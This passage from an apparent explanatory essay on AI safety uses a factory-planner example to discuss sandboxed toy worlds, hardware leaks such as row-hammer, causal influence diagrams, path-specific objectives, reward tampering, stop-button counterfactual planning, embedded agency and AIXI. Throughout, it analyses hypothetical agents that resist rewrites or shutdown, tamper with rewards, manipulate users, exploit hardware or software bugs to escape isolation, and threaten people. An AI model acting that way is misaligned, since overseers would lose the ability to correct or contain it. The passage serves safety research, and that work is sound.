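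Mennen suggests designing the AI so that it doesn't produce agents, or finding a reliable way to detect and reject designs that contain them. Another option is to let it create agents, but only ones that direct their efforts towards the toy world and build only agents with the same property. Mennen thinks that if someone could state that property exactly, people could even ask the AI to design its own more capable successor, then inspect the result and decide whether to run it. The AI would design the successor because that was its task, not for instrumental reasons.

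A commenter objected that "design it in such a way" isn't a method, and that one might as well say to design the AI to be friendly already. Mennen agreed that the step wouldn't be easy and might be about as hard as building an aligned general-purpose AI, but suspected it would be easier.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stays inside its "sandbox", which here means the permitted subject matter and not an enclosure around the program. The main purpose is to keep the model from learning about people, because without a detailed understanding of human behaviour it would be much less able to trick them.

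Unlike Mennen's proposal, which limits what the model's goal is about, STEM AI limits what the model thinks about. If STEM AI worked, the model would never consider how its overseers might interfere, so it wouldn't matter much whether interfering with them would help the model. But electronics is an engineering subject, so the model could still learn a great deal about processors and memory cells without learning any psychology. The transparency tools would have to check whether the model ever applied that knowledge to the machine it was running on.

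Designs that contain agents are a problem here too. Hubinger points out that a model that considers only its permitted subjects could still create other models that consider things outside them. He says developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective, or they could allow such searches but ensure that they are myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. He hopes either condition would be easier to enforce without human modelling, but says the right approach is somewhat unclear.

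He also thinks that STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits, for example by solving protein folding or curing major illnesses. However, it couldn't help people align later AIs, because that work involves thinking about humans. STEM AI might also make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

### Leaks out and leaks in

This assumes that the physical computer follows the abstract calculation. Another commenter on Mennen's post expected real hardware to break the isolation. Quantum cryptography is perfectly secure in theory, but the first working systems sometimes sent several particles instead of one, and an eavesdropper could intercept the extras. Ordinary computer memory has a comparable weakness called row-hammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row.

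Mennen replied that there are two kinds of leak. Leaks from the abstract process into the real world are unavoidable, since even looking at the result is one, but they didn't concern Mennen because the AI should have no incentive to exploit them. Leaks from the real world into the calculation are more serious, because the point is to keep outside events from affecting it. Mennen thought error detection and correction could probably make hardware as reliable as anyone wanted, but didn't claim to be an expert.

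The arithmetic supports this if errors are independent. Suppose a computer makes an error in one step out of a million. If three computers run the same calculation and take a majority vote, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail in the same step. The chance of that is about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or three in a trillion. With five computers, at least three must fail, and the chance drops to about 10 × (10^−6)^3, or one in a hundred thousand trillion.

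Row-hammer is a problem for this calculation because the program itself causes the errors. Three computers running the same program access their memory in the same pattern, so their errors may coincide. Row-hammer also weakens Mennen's distinction, since a program's effect on its hardware (a leak out) comes back as a flipped bit (a leak in).

Mennen's proposal was partly inspired by an experiment in which a search process found an unexpected leak. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, with a target of 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second). Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted the circuit to work without one and gave it ten transistors as its basic components.

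Layzell used an "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches that a PC could set to connect the transistors in different ways. The PC ran an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries many candidate circuits, then keeps and recombines those that score well. It built each candidate on the board and measured its output. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, and also a strong signal of any kind, even noise. Layzell added the second reward to give the search something to improve on at first, because transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance.

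Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

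Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and failed without it.

Mennen argues that an algorithm testing its designs in a computer model wouldn't have produced a radio receiver, because the model wouldn't have included radio signals from nearby PCs. A simulation allows only the interactions with the environment that its programmer has specified, and Mennen regards this restriction as the safety feature. Bird and Layzell make the same observation but consider it a drawback of simulation, because they wanted to understand how new senses evolve.

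The experiment is good evidence that the choice of testing ground matters, but weaker evidence that a simulation is sealed, because a simulation also runs on transistors. Digital chips suppress small disturbances by forcing each signal to be clearly high or clearly low. Bird and Layzell describe another experiment, by Adrian Thompson, in which evolution produced a circuit on a chip of this kind that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip that normal design rules would have prevented it from using. Thompson's algorithm could rearrange the chip's connections, which a program inside a simulation normally can't do. A simulation is safer when the programs inside it have less control over how the hardware runs.

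### When the physical world is the simpler explanation

The most serious objection in the thread is about what the AI would come to believe. Predicting a complicated toy world exactly takes too much computation, so a practical AI would run simulations and look for simplified models to plan with. One commenter pointed out that the AI might find a model that contains our physical world with the toy world running inside it. This model is false as a description of the abstract toy world. But if the AI tests it by trying to exploit a leak, the test will confirm it, because the simulation does run in the physical world.

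According to the commenter, a toy world is safe if and only if its description is simpler than a description of the physical world and the toy world together. If we measure descriptions in bits and halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit, the hypothesis with the shorter description starts out more probable. BoMAI used a prior that penalised memory to choose between hypotheses in a similar case.

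Suppose a direct description of the toy world takes 3,000 bits. Describing our universe's laws and starting conditions takes 2,000 bits, and specifying where to find the computer and how to read the toy world's state from its voltages takes another 1,100. The physical hypothesis therefore takes 3,100 bits, and the AI starts out treating the toy world alone as 2^100 times more probable. The real numbers could be very different.

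With these figures, the physical hypothesis is shorter whenever the direct description takes more than 3,100 bits. But extra detail doesn't always favour it. If the designers add 200 bits of arbitrary detail, such as the floor plan of an imaginary factory, both hypotheses have to specify it. The direct description grows to 3,200 bits and the physical hypothesis to 3,300, so the physical hypothesis is still 100 bits longer. If the 200 bits instead record the strengths and melting points of real metals, the physical hypothesis already implies them and stays at 3,100 bits. The direct description still grows to 3,200, which makes the physical hypothesis 2^100 times more probable.

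This complicates Mennen's plan, because a toy world for engineering needs this kind of realistic detail. Each time a design fails and people correct the toy physics, they make the toy world a little more like ours. The toy worlds with the largest safety margin are abstract games that have little to do with physical engineering.

Counting bits doesn't account for computation, though. Deriving the melting point of steel from the laws of physics takes a huge amount of calculation, and an AI with limited resources might never find that the shorter description fits. So a toy world could fail the commenter's test and still be safe in practice.

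The AI could also pass the test and become unsafe later. In the example of the 3,000-bit toy world, a hardware error might change one bit of the toy world's state against the rules. If the AI sees this, it has to reject the hypothesis that the rules always hold, because that hypothesis gives the change zero probability. The AI can replace it with the hypothesis that the toy world has occasional random glitches, which might take 20 more bits to describe. This version starts out 2^80 times more probable than the physical hypothesis.

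Suppose a bit in the toy world could flip at any of 2^40 combinations of place and time. Under the glitch hypothesis, there should be about one flip, equally likely at any of them, so the observed flip has a probability of about 2^−40. Under the physical hypothesis, which includes the fact that one memory chip runs hot, the probability is 2^−30. The AI might then try a row-hammer pattern that, under the physical hypothesis, has an even chance of flipping one particular bit. The table shows what happens if this works twice.

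| What the AI observes | Probability if the toy world has random glitches | Probability if the toy world runs on a physical computer | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | | | 2^80 to 1 for the toy world |
| One accidental error | 2^−40 | 2^−30 | 2^70 to 1 for the toy world |
| A successful test | 2^−40 | 2^−1 | 2^31 to 1 for the toy world |
| Another successful test | 2^−40 | 2^−1 | 2^8, or 256, to 1 for the physical world |

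The accidental error changes the odds by a factor of only about 1,000, while each successful test changes them by a factor of 2^39. A failed test would only halve the probability that the AI gives to the physical hypothesis. If the accidental error came from a cosmic ray that neither hypothesis could predict, it wouldn't change the odds.

An AI that trusted odds of 2^70 to 1 would have little reason to try the test. But a broad search tries many things without a reason for each. Layzell's algorithm, for example, found radio signals without any hypothesis about radio.

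The AI might also find clues about the outside world in the toy world's contents. In another forum proposal, the inhabitants of a simulated world get food by arranging numbered pebbles into correct prime factorisations. The proposer wanted them to discover a fast factoring method and argued that they could learn nothing about our physics. A commenter replied that they could infer the outside universe can produce intelligent beings who chose to simulate this world, and the proposer conceded that this undermined much of the argument. A toy world designed to solve human engineering problems might reveal just as much about its designers.

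### Fixing the AI's picture in advance

One reply to the description-length objection was that programmers could hard-code the AI's ontology, meaning the kinds of things it believes can exist. An AI that could describe the world only in terms of assembly lines, orders and finished goods could never hypothesize that a physical computer was running the factory.

The commenter who raised the objection didn't think a powerful AI could work like this. Knowing the rules of a world doesn't make it feasible to find the best plan. If the factory has ten machines with ten settings each, there are 10^10 possible orders at every step and 10^1,000 possible schedules for 100 steps. The AI has to search for simplified models, and the commenter argued that this search is what makes intelligence powerful.

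The AI does seem to need to search through hypotheses, but it could consider only those about patterns in factory quantities, such as "line 3 jams when it runs above 80% of capacity". Chess programs search enormous numbers of positions without any way to represent the room the computer is in. Restricting the hypotheses this way would make the AI less general. To solve more varied problems, it would need a richer language for its models, and a language rich enough to describe new machines may also be able to describe a computer.

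Even a strict ontology wouldn't stop the AI from using a leak. If a certain sequence of orders happens to flip a bit in the counter of finished goods, the AI can learn that the sequence raises the count without having any concept of memory cells, just as the evolved circuits needed no concept of a PC. Hiding a copy of itself or persuading an engineer to leave it running would be much harder, since those plans require a model of things its ontology leaves out.

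People could catch many of these accidental exploits by rerunning the winning plan on a different kind of computer. Because the goal is about an abstract calculation, any correct computer should give the same result, and a plan that relies on one machine's faulty memory will probably fail on another. Layzell's circuits were fragile in this way, and their output frequency changed by as much as 30% when he replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones. A rerun wouldn't expose an error in the toy world's program, because every computer would reproduce the error.

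## The case for leaving the machine outside and making plans ignore it

Mennen's AI would leave its computer alone because it regards itself as a calculation, but nobody in that discussion knew how to build an AI that sees itself that way. In another group of proposals, the agent knows that it runs on a physical computer, and the computer stays outside the domain. The designers instead change how the agent scores its options, so that it counts its actions' effects on the domain except for those that pass through its own machine.

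The factory planner gained 12 units of expected output by preventing a rewrite, and all 12 pass through the machine. If the planner leaves them out of its sum, it only loses 1 unit by preventing the rewrite, so it lets the engineers work. To program this, designers must be able to state exactly which effects count.

### Tracing the routes from action to reward

Researchers use causal influence diagrams for this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node is the agent's decision, a diamond is the utility it tries to maximise, and the other nodes are whatever else matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another.

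One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get clicks. The posts can affect clicks by two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to use the first route, choosing posts that suit the user. They don't want it to use the second, changing the user's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. It might do this by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

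An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its expected utility by influencing X separately from everything else that its decision affects. To test for one, imagine that the system shows the best posts it can find, but the user's opinions are what they would have been after some other choice of posts, d. Call the clicks in this imagined mixture U_(X_d) and the clicks in the ordinary case U. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing posts,

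E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Designers can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing any of the numbers. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible, and the diagram doesn't reveal how strong it would be.

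They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the utility in the causal diagram. The posts may still change what the user thinks, but that change no longer increases the system's reward. BoMAI's walls and reward timing blocked the unwanted causal path in the real world, whereas here the path still exists and designers remove it only from the agent's objective.

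### Crediting some routes and not others

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and so might the physical implementation of a reward function, since an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for doing so.

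The agent chooses the action a that maximises U(a, Z_ā), the reward that action would bring if the delicate part of the world developed as it would have after some default action ā. Designers can estimate this development, Z_ā, by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or by assuming it stays as it is now. Z_ā must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate part.

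In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. The designers intend the lower reward because they care about something the reward leaves out.

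The path-specific agent still responds to where the person actually is. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then took the short path because the person was already there.

The other test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less under the new objective than under ordinary training, and accuracy was similar. They still drifted because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

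So removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

### Planning as if the goal will stay the same

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies causal influence diagrams to an agent's own reward function. The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so it is part of the machine.

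One example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object earns +1 or −1, and the agent can switch a setting by standing on a particular square. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. A user in the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes over the user's square.

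The paper compares an ordinary agent with two that judge the future by their present reward function. These two differ in what they expect to do after a change:

| Agent | Reward function it uses to judge the future | How it expects to choose later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whichever is in force at the time | By whichever is in force at the time | Switches both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
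| Takes the change into account | The present one | By whichever is in force at the time | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Ignores the change | The present one | By the present one | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

The agent that takes the change into account foresees that, after a correction, it would work towards diamonds. That outcome scores worse under its current reward function, so it tries to avoid being corrected. The agent that ignores the change plans as if it will keep collecting rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user. After the correction, it starts planning for diamonds. It may waste effort this way, by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to clear them out.

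The result for the agent that ignores the change depends on the assumptions that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. The first assumption would fail, for instance, if other people could inspect the reward function, because the agent might then alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

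The learning method might determine which kind of agent designers get. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes next, naturally take the change into account. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action, may ignore it.

### The factory planner's sums

These papers don't analyze the case of a planner's entire computer, so applying them to the factory is an extrapolation. It means treating the planner's machine as the delicate part of the world and choosing a baseline for it.

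Designers could have the planner assume that the machine stays frozen in its present state and nobody will ever rewrite it. Or they could have the planner assume that the machine follows the course it would take if the planner sent only routine orders. The planner would then treat the chance of a rewrite as 0.2 whatever it did.

Suppose the planner can also load the factory with a complete schedule that nobody can cancel, and that doing so lowers output by 1 unit. The table gives the expected output of each option, using the earlier figures of 100 units without a rewrite and 40 with one.

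| Option | Real expected output | Score with the machine frozen | Score with the machine on its default course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the engineers alone | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| Prevent the rewrite | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Load a schedule that nobody can cancel | 99 | 99 | 99 |

With either baseline, preventing the rewrite scores 1 unit less than leaving the engineers alone. The planner also has no reason to persuade them to install an upgrade, because persuasion wouldn't change the machine's future in the planner's calculation.

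However, the default course is flawed because the planner predicts that a rewrite may be coming and gains 11 units by making its orders impossible to cancel. That gain counts because it passes through the factory, not the machine. The engineers could then rewrite the planner without resistance, but the factory would continue to follow the old planner's schedule. With the machine frozen, the planner doesn't predict a rewrite and won't give anything up to guard against one.

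Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled baseline, but freezing the machine seems safer here. Freezing it also prevents the planner from preparing for a rewrite in helpful ways, such as leaving the assembly lines in good order for its successor.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds a similar false assumption into an agent with a stop button. The agent works out the best action in an imaginary "planning world", where pressing the button doesn't stop it, and then takes that action in the real world. It has no direct incentive to keep people from pressing the button, but it may have an indirect one. Holtman describes an agent that threatens people to make them help it produce paperclips. The people in its planning world still care about the button, so the threat may work better if the agent first blocks their access to it.

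### Letting the orders out

Designers can't make the planner ignore its whole machine, because every order begins as a change in the machine. The processor works out the order, the memory holds it and a network port sends it down the cable. If the planner's calculation keeps all of these at their baseline, the order on the cable is always the baseline order. Suppose the baseline orders produce 80 units and the planner's best schedule would produce 100. The planner would score both at 80 and have no reason to prefer the better one.

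The designers therefore have to separate the output channel, which carries the current orders, from the rest of the machine:

Counted: action → output channel → factory output

Ignored: action → rest of the machine → later orders → factory output

Holtman's model makes a separation like this by treating the agent's sensors and actuators as part of the environment, so only signals enter and leave what he calls the compute core. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also say their results rely on "well-defined action and observation channels".

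The designers would also have to divide the memory, so that the planner's sum counts changes to notes and ignores changes to code, although both may be stored on the same chip. A planner that works over many steps has to store notes, such as a half-finished schedule, and if its sum treats the whole memory as fixed, it leaves out the benefit of writing them. A note can also work like code. If the planner follows whatever its notes contain, writing "disregard the engineers' next instruction" changes its behaviour just as an edit to the program would.

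The hardware doesn't need to isolate the output channel perfectly, because the separation happens in the planner's calculation. Sending orders might warm the processor, or an order might make the factory's computer send back a faulty message that overwrites the planner's code. A path-specific objective removes both routes from the calculation by cutting every causal arrow into the delicate part, including arrows from other parts of the world. The planner might still overwrite its code by accident, but it would get no credit for anything the new code achieved.

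A harder problem is deciding which hardware counts as the machine. A second computer could again help the planner find a better schedule. If the designers don't list that computer as part of the machine, the route through it counts in full, and the planner has a reason to take it over. If they list every computer, they include the one that runs the factory, and orders again have no effect. They could list every computer except the factory's, but the planner might then gain by running its calculations there. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide real settings into nodes.

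It would help if the designers blocked everything on the cable except valid factory orders. But even simple signals can have unexpected effects. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets players run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. If the factory program had a similar bug, the planner could use ordinary orders to run its own software on the factory's computer, which is outside the hardware that its plans ignore. So real hardware may allow a usable separation, but only if the program receiving the orders handles every possible sequence correctly.

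### What the planner neglects

A planner that ignores what happens to its machine has no reason to look after it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe this as a choice between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets users change it.

Suppose a demanding schedule would produce 103 units, but has a 50% chance of burning out the planner's processor midway and losing 60 of them. Its expected output is 103 − 0.5 × 60 = 73 units. A planner that assumes its processor will stay the same scores the schedule at 103 and chooses it over a safe one worth 100. Because the planner ignores this risk, engineers would have to add cooling or limit the processor's speed themselves.

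The planner also gives no weight to the equipment people use to correct it. If its messages overload the network engineers use to log in, the engineers lose access and the planner's score stays the same. Like the ice-cream agent, it would then carry on from the new situation without trying to undo the accident.

Holtman writes that an agent with no direct incentive to damage its stop button could still damage it while pursuing some other goal, because its model of the world is wrong, or by trying a random action while exploring. He concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as a reward function's implementation. For the factory planner, a locked server cabinet and a separate network line for the engineers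 would make accidents less likely.

The planner might also ignore useful warnings. An early version of the method appears in Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the original idea to Chris Olah. In the comments, one reader describes an AI that sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin landed heads, someone presses a button afterwards. Paperclips are valuable only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't.

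If a useful paperclip is worth 2 and a useful staple 1, making paperclips on heads and staples on tails would be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. But the AI ignores what the coin reveals about the button and always makes paperclips, which is worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. The reader wanted an AI that would notice people preparing to shut it down, infer that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown itself. A factory planner with its machine frozen wouldn't do this, because it plans as if the shutdown won't happen.

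### When something else stands in for the machine

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the method can fail even if designers remove the correct arrow. They describe a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace may come to overrate the mace and buy one. To stop the AI from manipulating players this way, the designers tell it to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

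But the player also learns how to use a mace by watching the opponent. In the AI's data, opinion and skill always change together, so the AI can't tell which one leads to the purchase. If it learns a model in which skill leads to the purchase, holding opinion fixed makes no difference, and the AI keeps choosing opponents with maces.

The same thing could happen to a factory planner that learns from past records. Suppose a maintenance light came on before every rewrite of the planner's code, and output fell afterwards. The planner might attribute the fall to the light. Even if its calculations assumed that its code would never change, it would then have a reason to keep the light off, perhaps by keeping the engineers away.

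In the comments, the researchers who developed the incentive concept agreed that an agent can influence something without having an incentive to, and they had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. The response was that the danger goes further, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Holtman suggested treating the player's skill the same way as the player's opinion, but noted that each additional cut makes the AI worse at its task. He prefers to say that such methods suppress an incentive rather than remove it.

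The simulated factory is a favourable case. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't establish path-specific effects over more than one step, but that designers can calculate them in a simulation. The factory's designers could run the simulation with the present planner in control throughout, instead of inferring the result from records. An agent running a physical factory would usually have to rely on past data, where a stand-in like the maintenance light could mislead it.

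Researchers have since applied causal influence diagrams to other problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions work that uses this family of models to study deception and manipulation as well as reward tampering, and *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) discusses causal influence for agents built on language models. But *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the incentive analysis descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph, and points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

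By the same reasoning, deleting an arrow from a diagram achieves nothing unless the agent's planning also ignores the route that the arrow represents. Designers can arrange this for a factory planner that scores its options with an explicit formula. It is much harder for an agent that learned to choose through training, because there may be no formula to edit.

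## The argument that no real boundary separates agent from world

To make the factory planner ignore its machine, designers would have to decide which hardware counts as the machine and which parts of its memory hold code. These decisions are likely to be difficult because, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, an agent in the real world consists of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings, with no crisp boundary between them. If they are right, designers can't determine whether the machine lies inside the domain by examining the machine alone. They have to choose a way of describing the situation, and the agent may come to describe it differently.

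### The player and the embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, Alexei, sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function that turns button presses into pixels, so he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce and pick the best. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it.

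"Embedded Agency" describes an agent, Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels and is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of material as everything else. These features are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a large enough environment might contain copies of her, which makes it unclear what counts as her output.

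Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They don't discuss local goals, so the consequences for the two placements are inferences from their argument.

Decision theory becomes difficult because Emmy's choice is just another fact about her environment, and she will make only one of the choices she is comparing. Suppose a program that knows its own source code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each option would pay. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the claim "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The program goes wrong like this:

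1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true too.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.

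With enough time to search, the program proves P and takes the $5. If the machine is inside the domain, the factory planner's own decision is one of the facts about the domain. A planner that reasoned through proofs might convince itself that output would fall to zero if it left the engineers alone, and it would never test that belief by leaving them alone.

In an outside placement, the orders enter the factory as button presses enter Alexei's game, and the factory's rules give a result for every possible order. The planner loses this advantage once it considers actions in the server room, because it is then reasoning about a place that contains itself. The engineers might also test a copy of the planner on a second server before deciding whether to rewrite it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whether an agent thinks it controls its copy's action depends on where it draws the boundary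 around itself.

The problem of embedded world-models is that an agent can't store a complete model of an environment that contains it, because the model would have to include the whole agent. With an inside placement, the planner can therefore never have an exact model of its domain. Many results about learning, including the theorems about BoMAI, assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without this assumption, the agent's probabilities can oscillate forever, and it may fail to identify causes. A simulated factory can be smaller than the planner, so an outside placement allows an exact model of the domain, though not of the server room. The lack of an exact model of the server room matters if the planner has to learn which causal routes pass through its machine before it can ignore them.

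Making a prediction can also change what happens. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road while the builders read the map and build the road somewhere else. Engineers who could read the planner's forecast of their next rewrite could likewise write something different, wherever the machine was.

Robust delegation is the task of creating a more intelligent successor that will still serve the original goal. Emmy faces this problem whenever she improves herself. A planner faces it too if its goal's domain includes its own computation. A badly designed successor would reduce its score, so it has a reason to be careful when changing itself and to distrust changes made by other people. A planner that treats its machine as unchanging has no reason to care about its successor, so the engineers have to do all the delegating, possibly to a system much more intelligent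 than they are.

Subsystem alignment concerns agents that arise inside other agents. An agent trying to save the world might create a part of itself that only tries to make money, and this part might suggest plans that make money and destroy the world. An agent can also create such a part by accident when it searches through possibilities that include other agents. A local goal doesn't limit the goals of whatever the search finds. If the goal's domain includes the planner's machine, a hostile program there would occupy memory that the goal covers, so the planner would have some reason to look for it. If the planner treats its machine as frozen, its calculation leaves out everything the program does there, including changes to later orders.

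### AIXI and the anvil

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to describe how agents like Alexei work. At step k, AIXI chooses its action a_k by this rule, where x_t stands for the observation and reward that arrive together at step t, r_t is the reward alone, and m is the last step:

a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(x_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(x_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × W

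W = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum in W covers AIXI's hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis q is a program for a universal computer, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program counts only if it produces the given observations and rewards when it receives AIXI's actions as input. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The first line adds up the rewards and averages the total over what AIXI might observe, with AIXI choosing the best action at every later step.

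AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive its actions as input, so they don't have to model how those actions are produced. AIXI is also uncomputable, while a computer could run any of these programs, so none of them can contain AIXI. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its source code.

Researchers call one consequence the anvil problem. Suppose AIXI somehow runs on a physical computer with an anvil hanging above it, and one of its actions drops the anvil. AIXI may have seen anvils crush other computers and may predict that this one will be crushed too, but by default it will still expect to see the wreckage and then choose its next action.

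AIXI's hypotheses include a program in which all rewards stop after the anvil falls. But if describing this exception takes 15 extra bits, that program starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of one in which rewards continue. AIXI's experience so far can't change this ratio, because AIXI has never been destroyed. The penalty depends on how hard the exception is to describe, not on what anvils do to computer chips. Engineers could give AIXI low rewards whenever it went near the anvil, but they would have to do the same for every other way of breaking a computer.

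The same omission might make AIXI easy to correct. The formula assumes that AIXI will choose every later action itself, much as a planner with a frozen machine assumes that nobody will rewrite the machine. AIXI might not interfere with the engineers, for the same reason that it would drop the anvil.

This protection isn't reliable, though. AIXI can't represent a change to its own code, but it can represent an environment in which, once the engineers arrive, its actions have no effect and the factory receives someone else's orders. It might form this hypothesis after seeing them replace other controllers, and it would then have a reason to keep them out. The methods that make a planner ignore its machine are more dependable because they remove the machine's future from the planner's score, rather than relying on the agent not to find another way to describe a rewrite.

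### Making the agent explain its own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to remove the boundary from AIXI. In "joint AIXI", each hypothesis uses the same rules to generate the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent's own actions then become evidence about the world, because a hypothesis that predicted the latest action gains weight.

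Wyeth and Hutter test the idea in about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its reward is whatever it has just output. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, because the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed amount. If that probability were only 0.9 on 50 occasions, joint AIXI would give the whole sequence a probability of at most 0.9^50, or about half a percent. With more such occasions, this falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the rule is one of its hypotheses and keeps a fixed share of the weight.

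The result depends on a worst-case assumption. Joint AIXI's actions come from a process that isn't among its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. No computer program could generate the troublesome sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce them. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They weren't offering joint AIXI as a solution, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach.

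They also prove that if joint AIXI's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps running, even if an adversary chooses the agent's actions. The probabilities can otherwise add up to less than 1 because some of its hypotheses allow the sequence to stop. For example, if it gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, dividing both by 0.7 makes them about 0.86 and 0.14.

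A simulated factory with fixed rules is an environment of this kind. But placing the agent's computation inside the domain adds the server that runs it, which can fail at random. Wyeth and Hutter think their positive result probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness.

Wyeth and Hutter consider another approach, reflective AIXI, more promising. Its hypotheses can use an "oracle" about programs like themselves, so the agent can reason about itself. This avoids the problems with joint AIXI and could lead to a practical approximation. However, it assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

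### An agent that its environment computes

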